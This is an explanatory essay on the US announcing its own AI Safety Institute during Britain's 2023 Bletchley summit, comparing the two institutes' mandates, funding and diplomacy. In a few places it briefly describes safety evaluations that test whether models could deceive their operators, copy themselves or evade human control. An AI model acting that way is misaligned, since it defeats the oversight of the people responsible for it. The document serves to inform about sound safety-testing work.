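# The US announcement of its own AI Safety Institute during the UK's Bletchley summit

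## What Britain had planned before the summit

Six days before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised the world's first AI safety institute. On 1 November 2023, the summit's first day, the United States announced that it would set up its own. One critic called the timing "insensitive", BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported, but a British official responded that the US government had told Britain of its plan months before.

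### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks but cannot make rules. The earliest detailed design is in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper presented to Parliament in November. It gives the institute three functions: running evaluations, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

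An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The British institute planned to start with four kinds. The first would test whether a model could help a malicious user with a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon. The second would examine effects on society, such as biased outputs or manipulation. The third would test how easily a determined attacker could break a model's safeguards. The fourth would look at loss of control, such as whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself without help.

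Britain's institute would not certify any system as "safe" or be responsible for decisions about release, so a company could get a worrying result and launch the model anyway. The UK government also conceded that evaluations might miss some of what a model can do, and hoped they would serve as something like an early warning system.

The British government used the term "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, a definition set out by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023). In October 2023 these were mostly very large transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, and the policy paper acknowledges that the term is contested. The institute's remit also covered systems built for one task if they could do serious harm.

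Sunak argued that governments should run such tests, even though developers already did, because companies competing to build the best models fastest should not be "marking their own homework". The policy paper argued more practically that developers' safety research followed no common standard, most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's advice on a nerve agent would work, a tester has to know things that a government would not want to share with a software firm.

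### From taskforce to institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. A ministerial statement to Parliament described the taskforce's original aim as helping the country adopt the next generation of safe AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual State of AI report, became its chair in June. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and the team was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid pandemic.

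On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its shift towards evaluating risk. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that when Hogarth arrived, a department of about 1,500 civil servants employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of such experience between them. By 30 October, Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years and counted 11 partner organisations. This is an odd way to measure a testing team, since it adds up careers and doesn't show how many models anyone had tested. One early partner was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already examined OpenAI and Anthropic models before release for signs that they could replicate themselves.

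On 7 June, while Sunak was in Washington, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* announced an autumn meeting at which countries, companies and researchers would agree measures to evaluate and monitor the worst risks. Sunak wanted President Biden's support. Britain had a particular reason to seek it, because it was outside the European Union and had no seat when American and EU officials met in Sweden in May to discuss AI rules, as Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK in His Meeting* pointed out. When reporters asked why anyone should listen to a "mid-size country", Sunak replied that only Britain and the US had brought together the three leading companies with large language models, according to ITV's *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023).

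Sunak came home with at least a public show of support. "I'm delighted the US is supporting our summit," he said, according to Morningstar's *UK PM Sunak talks Ukraine with Biden, seeks to boost post-Brexit UK*. Standing beside Biden at the White House, he also said that the two had agreed to work together on AI safety. Neither remark mentions US backing for a British institution with a worldwide role, which would have been a much larger commitment than supporting a summit.

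Five days after the summit announcement, Sunak (2023) said in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. This access was the taskforce's main asset, and it depended on the companies' goodwill.

In October, Politico reported that Britain was pitching the plan to "like-minded countries", which suggests a group of allies more than a global body. At the same time, Sunak was pressing governments to describe AI at the summit as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch (2023) in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*.

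In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023), Sunak announced "the world's first AI Safety Institute", which would examine and test new types of AI for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. He ruled out a rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Testing was therefore Britain's alternative to early legislation. To support the country's claim to lead, he cited the £100 million, which he said exceeded any other country's spending on AI safety, and the access that the companies had granted. He also promised to make the institute's work "available to the world" and proposed an international expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of the science.

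ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) noted that Sunak gave few specifics in the speech about how the institute would function or whether the law would oblige companies to submit their models. The policy paper gave more detail a week later. The taskforce would become the institute, and Hogarth would remain chair. Its annual funding would stay at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. Access to models remained voluntary.

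### How far Britain wanted a single hub

Britain may have wanted to be one important centre of AI safety work among several, or the single hub that tested models on behalf of everyone. A single hub would leave little room for an American institute, unlike a network of national institutes sharing methods and results.

Sunak made the boldest statement on record in his London Tech Week speech in June, when he said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". The institute he announced in October, however, had no regulatory powers. Press reports around his Washington visit, a few days before the speech, were more concrete. ITV wrote of hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre in the style of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Bloomberg wrote that Sunak "harbors hopes of establishing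 a global watchdog in London", and the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* listed a global watchdog among the things he would propose in Washington. Neither news report quotes him proposing one, and the official announcement of the summit mentions only an "international framework".

There is less evidence that Britain planned a single testing hub. It comes chiefly from the Guardian, which reported that some officials hoped other countries would endorse the taskforce as an international testing centre. The Guardian did not name these officials, and they may not have included the Prime Minister. It also reported before the summit that agreement on a new international body was unlikely. So even if the hope was widely shared in Whitehall, Britain already had little prospect of fulfilling it before the American announcement.

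Outside observers at the time also saw a smaller plan. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published on the day of Sunak's speech, called the government's stated objectives "relatively modest" and the institute "a long way from a global governance model". It said the institute might one day lead to something like the IPCC. Such a body would pool and summarise evidence, which is compatible with many countries doing their own tests.

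Official documents do use the word "hub", but it is easy to misread. The policy paper aims to make the UK "a global hub for safety research". *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's press release for the launch on 2 November, quotes Sunak as saying that the institute would "act as a global hub on AI safety". Yet the same press release presents the new US institute as a partner, along with the government of Singapore. By then at least, ministers were using "hub" to mean a leading centre with foreign partners. They may have had little choice, since the Americans had made their announcement the day before, and a press release from November cannot establish what officials wanted in September.

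On balance, the documents show that Britain wanted to lead and to have the most important institute. Sunak did not ask other governments to leave the testing to Britain in either of his two speeches. The claim that Britain wanted a monopoly depends on reading too much into the June remark about regulation, or on people whose names and seniority nobody has published.

### The American side on 30 October

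Earlier in 2023, the Biden administration had persuaded AI companies to make voluntary commitments on safety, security and transparency, Axios reported. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, had also already published an AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI.

On 30 October Biden issued an executive order, a directive to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. According to Axios, its release was timed to come just before Vice President Kamala Harris's trip to the summit. The order covers subjects ranging from hiring discrimination to visas, but the parts on testing concern what the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) calls a "dual-use foundation model". This is a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to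 perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control by deception, so the category overlaps heavily with what Britain called frontier AI.

The U.S. government gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing such models. The companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights from theft, and the results of red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm. Until officials wrote a more precise rule, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the cluster's theoretical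 capacity was at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of exactly that size would take 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general threshold for models.

These reporting duties were legally binding under the Defense Production Act, whereas Britain had promises. The companies still did the testing, and the reporting section did not require them to give government testers access to a model. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The Department of Energy had the same deadline for a plan to develop tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats.

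The order does not mention an AI safety institute. It comes close to the phrase in a few places. There is an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, but this is a committee to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security on critical infrastructure. There are at least four new National AI Research Institutes, but these are part of a research programme that already had 25 of them. The American institute announced two days later was therefore a separate step, although much of the work it would need to do was already on NIST's list. (The order itself is no longer in force: according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, its rescission came on 20 January 2025.)

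The two governments also differed in emphasis. ITPro Today contrasted Sunak's warnings about losing control of AI with the White House's attention to bias, lost jobs and national security. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the US, said Sunak had focused on extreme risks to avoid repeating work under way in the G7 and elsewhere. The contrast is a bit overdrawn, given how much of the order deals with weapons and cyberattacks. The governments differed more importantly in what they could do. Britain had a team of researchers and a promise of access, while the US had most of the leading companies and the power to demand information, but no dedicated institute yet to run the tests.

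### The summit and the Bletchley Declaration

The summit opened on 1 November with demonstrations by the taskforce, according to the AI Safety Institute. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, describes eight roundtables that took up most of that day, four on the risks of frontier AI and four on making it safer. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts. The European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, Data Center Dynamics reported in *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak*. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies across our countries", with tools for safety testing and more public-sector expertise. They accepted that national approaches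 might differ.

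## What the United States announced on 1 November 2023

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) at Bletchley Park on the morning of 1 November, and Vice President Harris announced it again in London early that afternoon. Harris did not go to Bletchley until the next day. Many accounts treat the two announcements as one.

### The order of events

On 26 October, the day of Sunak's Royal Society speech, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023) had announced that Harris would give "a major policy speech" in London on 1 November and represent the US at the summit on 2 November.

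News of the institute came out on the morning of the speech, through material the White House gave reporters. By 09:22, Hughes (2023), in *Vice president Harris sets out measures to limit risk*, had quoted lines that Harris delivered four hours later and reported the White House as saying that an American institute would work alongside its British counterpart. MacAskill, previewing the speech for Reuters, described the institute's foreign partnerships in almost the same words as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on the day's initiatives. Reporters therefore probably had the fact sheet, or something close to it, before Harris spoke.

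Data Center Dynamics reported that Raimondo made her announcement in the summit's opening plenary session, where Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese computer scientist, and Věra Jourová of the European Commission also spoke. Michelle Donelan, Britain's Technology Secretary, opened the summit (*Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). The UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed comments from "nations at the frontier of AI development" straight after her remarks.

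In the prepared text of *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) welcomed the launch of Britain's institute and, in the same sentence, said that the US would create its own at NIST. She also promised a formal partnership between the two. Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters, in *U.S. to launch its own AI Safety Institute*, that she told the audience she would "almost certainly be calling on many of you" when she discussed the consortium of companies and universities that would support the American institute.

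Her department issued a press release the same day. NIST's invitation to join the consortium was filed with the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, at 8:45 that morning, or 12:45 in London if the filing stamp uses Washington time. NIST must have done at least some of the paperwork in advance.

Harris walked to the podium at the US Embassy in London at 1:44 pm and finished speaking at 1:59, according to Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. About 250 people from companies, universities, charities and foreign governments attended, as did former Prime Minister Theresa May.

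### Why some reports credit Harris and others Raimondo

Near the start of the speech announcing the institute, Harris said that she would take part in Sunak's summit "tomorrow" (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Two news reports are therefore wrong to place the speech at the summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* says she gave it at Bletchley Park on 1 November. PetaPixel's *Vice President Kamala Harris Announces AI Safety Institute* (2023), which relied on a report in Engadget, also places her at the summit and gives the day as Tuesday, although 1 November was a Wednesday.

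Official statements credited different people with the announcement. That evening, the White House's follow-up release, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, listed the institute among the initiatives Harris had announced in London. The next day, NIST (2023) said the announcement had come at the British summit and named only Raimondo as taking part. A reader who combined the two could wrongly conclude that Harris announced the institute at Bletchley. Press reports also differed. Reuters credited Raimondo in its report from the summit, while Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) credited Harris at the embassy. In remarks at a workshop on 17 November, NIST credited both, which is the most accurate version. Raimondo spoke first, but Harris was the more senior official, and the White House had built its publicity around her speech.

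The speakers also differed slightly on whether the institute already existed. Harris said that she and Biden "have established" it, while Raimondo said that the US "will create" it. Raimondo's wording was more accurate, because the institute did not yet have a director.

### The American mandate

The White House gave the fullest account of the institute's job. The institute would turn NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into something organisations could apply, by developing guidelines, tools, benchmarks (standard tasks for scoring models) and best practices for evaluating and reducing dangerous capabilities. It would also conduct evaluations, including red-teaming, and write technical guidance for regulators considering rules on watermarking AI-generated content, authenticating human-made content, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy.

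The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), said the institute would lead the government's efforts on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". But in its list of specific tasks, the institute would develop standards and provide "testing environments for researchers", which sounds more like building facilities for others to use. Raimondo's speech had the same emphasis, and Harris mentioned only standards. Of the four descriptions published that day, only the White House fact sheet said plainly that the institute would run its own evaluations, so a reader on 1 November could reasonably have been unsure how much testing the Americans meant to do themselves.

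NIST called the consortium a "core element" of the institute. Its Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), listed nine tasks for the consortium, including guidance on red-teaming, benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, test environments, tools for authenticating digital content, and research on how people make sense of AI. Members would sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise, data, models, or office space for visiting researchers. NIST would choose from complete applications on a first come, first served basis and start no earlier than 4 December.

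Any organisation with something to contribute could apply, including the companies whose models the institute would evaluate. That gave NIST access to knowledge it lacked, but it also let developers help design the tests for their own products. This raised a concern similar to Sunak's objection to companies marking their own homework. Britain's institute raised the same concern to some extent, because it hoped to borrow some of the companies' staff.

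### How it compared with Britain's institute

The American institute, as first described, would mainly produce standards and guidance, whereas the British one was mainly a testing and research team. The UK government said at the launch on 2 November that its institute would test models before and after release. The institute's first task was to set up the processes needed for powerful models expected in 2024, including open-source ones. The British launch paper also set out a research programme, with possible projects on why evaluators underestimate what a system can do and on safer ways to build AI. None of the American documents of 1 November contains a comparable research agenda.

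However, the Americans took on work that was marginal or absent in the British plan, such as developing watermarking standards and training a future AI safety workforce. The difference suits the two host organisations, since NIST had spent decades writing measurement standards for industry and Britain's taskforce had spent five months hiring AI researchers.

The two mandates overlapped most on measuring dangerous capabilities and on red-teaming, and both included discrimination. Each institute would support regulators but would not be a regulator itself. The American institute would provide technical guidance, and the British one would provide tools that, according to the UK government, might be used to check whether a company had complied with a country's rules, for example.

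The two plans were different enough to complement each other, but they didn't divide the types of testing between the two countries. The plans became even more alike in early 2024, when Elizabeth Kelly became the American institute's first director. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, she described its mandate as developing guidelines, evaluating models and pursuing fundamental research. The last two were also the first two functions of Britain's institute.

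### Money and staff at the start

Britain's institute began with much greater resources than the American one. It inherited the taskforce's £100 million and its researchers, and it had priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of supercomputers. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that by 5 February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers, planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing unreleased models.

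The White House announced no budget for the American institute. In January 2024, four U.S. senators wrote to colleagues asking for $10 million to establish it. NIST would spend the money on experts in red-teaming and evaluation, a joint research centre and the consortium. After Kelly's appointment, VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reported that it was still unclear where the money would come from. Congress's spending bill for 2024 eventually allowed "up to $10 million", according to the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*.

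At the exchange rate of the time, £100 million was more than ten times that amount. The comparison somewhat overstates Britain's advantage, because the £100 million was not a budget for a single year, and the American institute could draw on NIST, which VentureBeat said had about 3,400 staff and an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion. But VentureBeat also described NIST as underfunded, and most of its staff worked on other things.

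### Harris's speech and the "full spectrum" of risk

Harris spoke for about 15 minutes and mentioned the institute in one sentence, saying it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". She did not mention the British institute, although the White House fact sheet named it as a partner.

She spent much more of the speech on what AI safety should mean. She began with the dangers that had dominated the run-up to the summit, such as cyberattacks on a new scale and AI-designed bioweapons. She agreed that these were profound and demanded global action. She then described harms that were already happening: an older man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman's abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father is in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether each case was "not existential"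 for the person or the family. Her fourth example was disinformation, which she called existential for democracy. She concluded that any definition of AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

Harris's argument depends on using "existential" in two senses. Losing healthcare can ruin or end a person's life, but human extinction is a different kind of event, and using the same word for both doesn't help a government decide how to divide its money and researchers between them. Harris did not rank the risks or propose a way to do so. She didn't really need the wordplay to argue for addressing present harms, because people were already suffering them and the case for action didn't depend on a forecast about future models.

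Her examples also did not fit the new institute well. Insurance algorithms and facial recognition are usually narrow systems built for one purpose, and the Commerce Department wanted the institute to concentrate on the most advanced models. Her examples were closer to another of the day's initiatives, the White House's draft rules for the federal government's own use of AI in areas such as health, employment and law enforcement. The rules would have required agencies to assess a system's effects, monitor it, and offer people a way to appeal, but they would not have applied to private insurers.

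Harris's "full spectrum" was closer to British policy than her speech might suggest, and the two governments disagreed more about emphasis than about how to define AI safety. The British launch paper defines AI safety as covering harms to individuals and groups as well as nations and the world, and includes psychological, social and economic harm. That paper came out a day after Harris spoke, but the summit programme of 16 October already had a session on election disruption, bias, crime and inequality. The other three sessions on risk dealt with misuse, sudden jumps in capability and loss of control.

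Sunak and Harris were further apart on legislation. Sunak had ruled out a rush to regulate. Harris called AI companies' voluntary commitments "an initial step" and said that, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, public safety and democracy. She wanted Congress to pass laws that made AI safer without stifling innovation.

She also said that the administration intended its domestic AI policies to "serve as a model for global policy", because AI developed in one country could affect billions of people elsewhere. She named the G7, the United Nations and governments from the "Global North to the Global South" when discussing international work. She mentioned the summit only once, at the beginning.

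Harris also announced that 30 countries, including Britain, had joined an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The White House later raised the count to 31, adding Canada. Ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest, twenty times what the senators later requested for the institute. The fact sheet also listed a virtual hackathon to build tools against AI-generated scam calls, a call for international standards on labelling AI-made content, and a planned pledge with the 38-country Freedom Online Coalition on governments' use of AI.

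Half an hour before the speech, the Vice President's office sent a background note to the press pool, the small group of reporters who share their material with other outlets. An unnamed White House official wrote that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and that the US could prompt global action "in a way that only the United States can". Bilbassy-Charters, the pool reporter, circulated the note at 13:16. It is good evidence of how the White House wanted journalists to understand the speech. Hughes had already written in the British press that morning that Harris would stress America's continuing leadership. The official did not mention the new institute by name, and Harris never used the phrase about re-asserting leadership, though she came close with the line about American policy as a model for the world.

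## Was Britain upstaged?

Journalists who wrote that the US had upstaged Sunak could have meant that it drew attention away from his summit, that it refused to let Britain lead on AI safety, or that Harris had rebuked the summit for dwelling on extreme risks. The evidence for these claims differs a lot. Some of the coverage was about Biden's executive order of 30 October, not the institute.

### The timing

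"The US definitely cut across the summit," said Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). He called the timing "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead. Bloomberg's reporters added that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention, and that her team was pleased with how much she got. They named no source for either claim.

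Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt of Politico (2023) were blunter in *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit kicks off*. Their report begins "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss" and describes her walking out to a brass band. Further down, several officials say that Harris had pushed the administration to have a finished executive order and other announcements ready. Her aides often remarked that she "doesn't like to come empty handed" on trips. So Harris did want news to announce in London, but most politicians want that on a foreign visit, and it doesn't show that she wanted Sunak to get less coverage.

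TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) similarly said that the American announcements "threatened to overshadow" Britain's claim to leadership. In ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, Rory Bathgate wrote that the US had largely used the summit to promote its domestic agenda. He was nearly as critical of Britain. News of publicly funded supercomputers came out halfway through the summit, and Donelan used it to talk of cementing Britain's place as a world leader. Bathgate called this "unmistakably the language of competition".

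The most quotable version of the charge comes from Nover's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, which GZERO Media (2023) published on 7 November. Nover wrote that Biden had stolen some of Sunak's thunder by signing the executive order, but did not mention the institute. Sunak's best-known reply also concerned the order, along with Harris's speech. Asked about the stolen-thunder claim on Politico's *Power Play* podcast, he said he thought "actually the opposite" and was pleased that the US had chosen the moment of his summit for both.

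A British official told Bloomberg that the US had informed Britain of its plan for the institute months earlier and had intended the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the policy announcements. Both officials spoke anonymously and had good reason to play down a quarrel, and the American did not confirm that Britain had months of notice.

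The public documents support a weaker claim, that officials had probably discussed the partnership between the two institutes before Raimondo spoke. The partnership was already in her prepared text, and the UK government's press release a day later quoted her as saying that the institutes would work "together in lockstep". The documents don't show whether those discussions had lasted days or months.

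If the British official was right, Menon's charge is much weaker where the institute is concerned. Britain would have known about the American plan and still given Raimondo a place in the opening session. Sunak would also have known, when he promised the world's first institute on 26 October, that an American one was about to follow. That may be why he made the promise before the summit instead of at it, although this is conjecture. But the official's account does not cover the embassy speech, and the US could have given Britain plenty of notice while still acting for its own advantage.

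Other British replies were cheerful but not very informative, since a host government would say these things whether or not it felt upstaged. According to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures*, Downing Street called Harris's visit "great", and a source there said of her speech, "It's all part of it." James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, told TIME, "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing." On 9 November Donelan told the Commons that the government had "surpassed all expectations" by securing an agreement on testing models before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

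There is less evidence about how much attention Sunak lost. Harris took a share of the coverage, but the summit stayed in view. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, recalled prime-time news full of driverless cars and possible cancer cures, which he thought would have felt like a clear win for the Prime Minister. *Data Policy Digest* (2023), published by the campaign group Connected by Data two weeks after the summit, gave the American announcements three entries in a much longer list of summit news, and mentioned the US institute only in passing, in its entry on the British one. Harris did well in the American press, and on the evening of her speech the White House circulated four articles about it, from the Associated Press, the Washington Post, the New York Times and The Hill.

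### Who was to lead

Harris gave the clearest evidence that the US meant to lead. On 30 October, standing beside Biden before he signed the executive order, she said that America could "build global consensus in a way that no other country can". John Thornhill, who quoted her in a Financial Times column, praised her honesty but not her diplomacy. The unnamed official who briefed the press pool two days later was therefore repeating what Harris had already said in public. The White House said in its fact sheet on the London initiatives that they "demonstrate U.S. leadership on AI".

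Harris's aides went further, telling Daniels and Manancourt that one of her goals was to tell the world that America's approach should be the blueprint for every country, including Britain. "You're picking up what we're putting down," one White House official said. Anonymous boasting to reporters normally deserves some suspicion, but this fits the hope Harris expressed at the embassy that American policy would be a model for others. It is also compatible with the British official's account, since the Americans could have told London about the institute months ahead and still wanted to be in charge.

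Raimondo's remarks support this argument less than they seem to. Her prepared text emphasised cooperation, saying that even as "nations compete vigorously", countries must look for global solutions to global problems. Bloomberg reported her telling the summit that "we will compete as nations", which sounds like a challenge to the hosts. It also reported her call for cooperation, but as a concession, with competition as the main point.

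She may have put it that way on the day. Sandle and Holton quoted her as saying "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up", which is not in the prepared text either, so she departed from her script. But even Bloomberg's version is about nations in general. The prepared text goes on to describe how superpowers cooperated in the nuclear age, which suggests she was thinking of China more than Britain.

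The US could also want to lead without refusing Britain the lead. Bloomberg's reporters wrote that the US was "reluctant to cede much of a leadership role", and the Guardian described powers jostling for position. The Spectator's *Sunak’s AI summit has achieved little on its own* (2023) went further and said that Sunak had had to acknowledge two institutes "rather than just one institute as he has previously proposed". That overstates his proposal, since he had promised the first institute, not the only one. The Labour MP Darren Jones blamed the British government, not the Americans, for ending up with a UK-only body.

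Britain was poorly placed to claim the lead alone. Bloomberg put investment in the British AI industry at $4.4 billion in the previous year, less than a tenth of the American figure. Thornhill noted that the US had produced more than 70% of the most cited AI research papers over three years. Nine of the ten leading research institutions were American, and the tenth, DeepMind in London, belonged to Google. Daniels and Manancourt noted that Britain was relying on its head start. Bloomberg also saw Sunak's request in June for Biden's backing as a sign of Britain's junior status.

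Britain could bring people together, and the Americans gave it credit for that. As she left Bletchley, Harris told reporters that Sunak "has shown great leadership" in assembling the leaders, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023). She also said there had been a lot of appreciation for America's role in spearheading safeguards. Her praise for Sunak did not extend to his institute or his approach to regulation.

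At his closing press conference, Sunak called it "a very welcome development" that countries like the US were creating institutes, and said he had wanted the summit to bring close work with the Americans. He added that AI "doesn't respect borders", Data Center Dynamics reported. The New Statesman had already rejected the idea of a snub that morning, arguing that the aim of the conference was to get AI more attention. Its argument is more persuasive than the official reassurances because the magazine was otherwise critical of Sunak's policy.

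### Harris and the summit's focus on extreme risks

Daniels and Manancourt called Harris's "full spectrum" passage "a gentle rebuke" to a summit with a "laser focus" on existential risk. American officials, trying to stay diplomatic, partly confirmed this by telling the reporters that Harris had intentionally included present harms. Her message was not a surprise, because Stickings (2023), in *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks*, had reported it in The National the day before she spoke.

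She also took the message to Bletchley. According to a White House note that Green circulated on 2 November, Harris would tell the closed sessions that no conversation about AI's future could sideline workers, civil rights advocates, researchers and affected communities. The British government had refused to invite the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, which had helped coordinate an open letter with more than 100 signatories demanding that such voices be heard. If Harris kept to the note, her remarks criticised the hosts more pointedly than anything in her embassy speech. She said afterwards that her message had been well received.

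Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, responded to the complaint about its focus by telling reporters at Bletchley that the division between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", because companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than the current ones. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thought that dangerous models were decades away, but it doesn't really answer Harris, who was talking about harm that existing systems had already done.

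Sunak praised Harris's speech when they met at Downing Street that afternoon, though he could hardly have criticised a guest in public. "Your speech today was incredibly significant," he told her, according to the American Presidency Project's *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister* (2023).

The Americans' own conduct offers a better defence of the summit. That same morning Raimondo had told the delegates that they were there "to address the unique dangers of the most advanced AI", which is almost exactly how the British described the summit's purpose. The British agenda had also changed. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told TIME that early signs had pointed to a summit almost entirely about distant harms, but that its scope seemed to have widened late in the process. Harris's criticism therefore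 applied more to the summit Britain had promoted than to the one that took place.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the summit but thought Harris had handled the subject "a little more deftly" than Sunak. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he wrote that Sunak had struggled to balance a probably remote existential threat against the benefits of AI and its practical risks. Martin feared that governments would repeat an error from the early years of cyber security, when they prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" and paid too little attention to the flawed software behind everyday theft and disruption.

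### Did the summit succeed anyway?

Martin thought the summit was a very good idea and, on the whole, very well executed. He disliked reports that the US had "upstaged" it by publishing a detailed AI policy on its eve (he too meant the executive order), and suggested that a more optimistic country would have seen a smaller power's initiative as a "forcing function" on a superpower.

Officials' accounts to Politico give his reading some support, since Harris had pressed colleagues to finish the order in time for her to promote it on her travels. But the New Statesman argued that the US had been moving towards more regulation "summit or no summit", and cited the US declaration on military AI in February and US talks with the European Union. Both could be right if the summit affected when the Americans acted more than whether they did. The Spectator's *Sunak’s Bletchley Park gamble pays off*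 (2023) sided with Martin, saying that the US and the EU were copying Britain's taskforce and institute. The magazine had published the opposite verdict less than a day earlier.

Gill also thought Sunak's gamble had paid off. Governments and companies had agreed on testing, Yoshua Bengio was to lead a report on the state of the science, and other countries would host further summits. Gill wrote that two weeks earlier this would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". He mentioned the debate about upstaging only in a parenthesis, citing a Financial Times item of 3 November headed "America is a friend, it's not trying to 'upstage' the UK". Still, he believed other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership and might not do so again.

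The University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) shows how far specialists disagreed. Keegan McBride, a lecturer in AI and government, said Britain had tried to set the rules for AI development but failed because the executive order and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a separate set of principles for AI developers, had undercut it. The philosopher Carissa Véliz called the American order "a much more successful effort". Neither blamed the US institute. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, counted "the safety institutes", in the plural, among the summit's concrete results. He therefore saw the US institute, which Menon considered an American intrusion, as partly a British achievement.

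Think tank reviewers were also divided. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the summit "a substantive contribution" to global AI governance. A writer for Australia's Lowy Institute thought it produced better optics than substance and dismissed the Bletchley Declaration as a jumble of platitudes.

Sunak's main success at the summit may have added little, which would be a separate and more damaging problem than the American announcements. Companies agreed to give governments early access to their models, but TIME pointed out that Sunak had announced something very similar in June and did not explain what had changed. He also did not say whether testers would get the models' weights or only be able to send the models questions.

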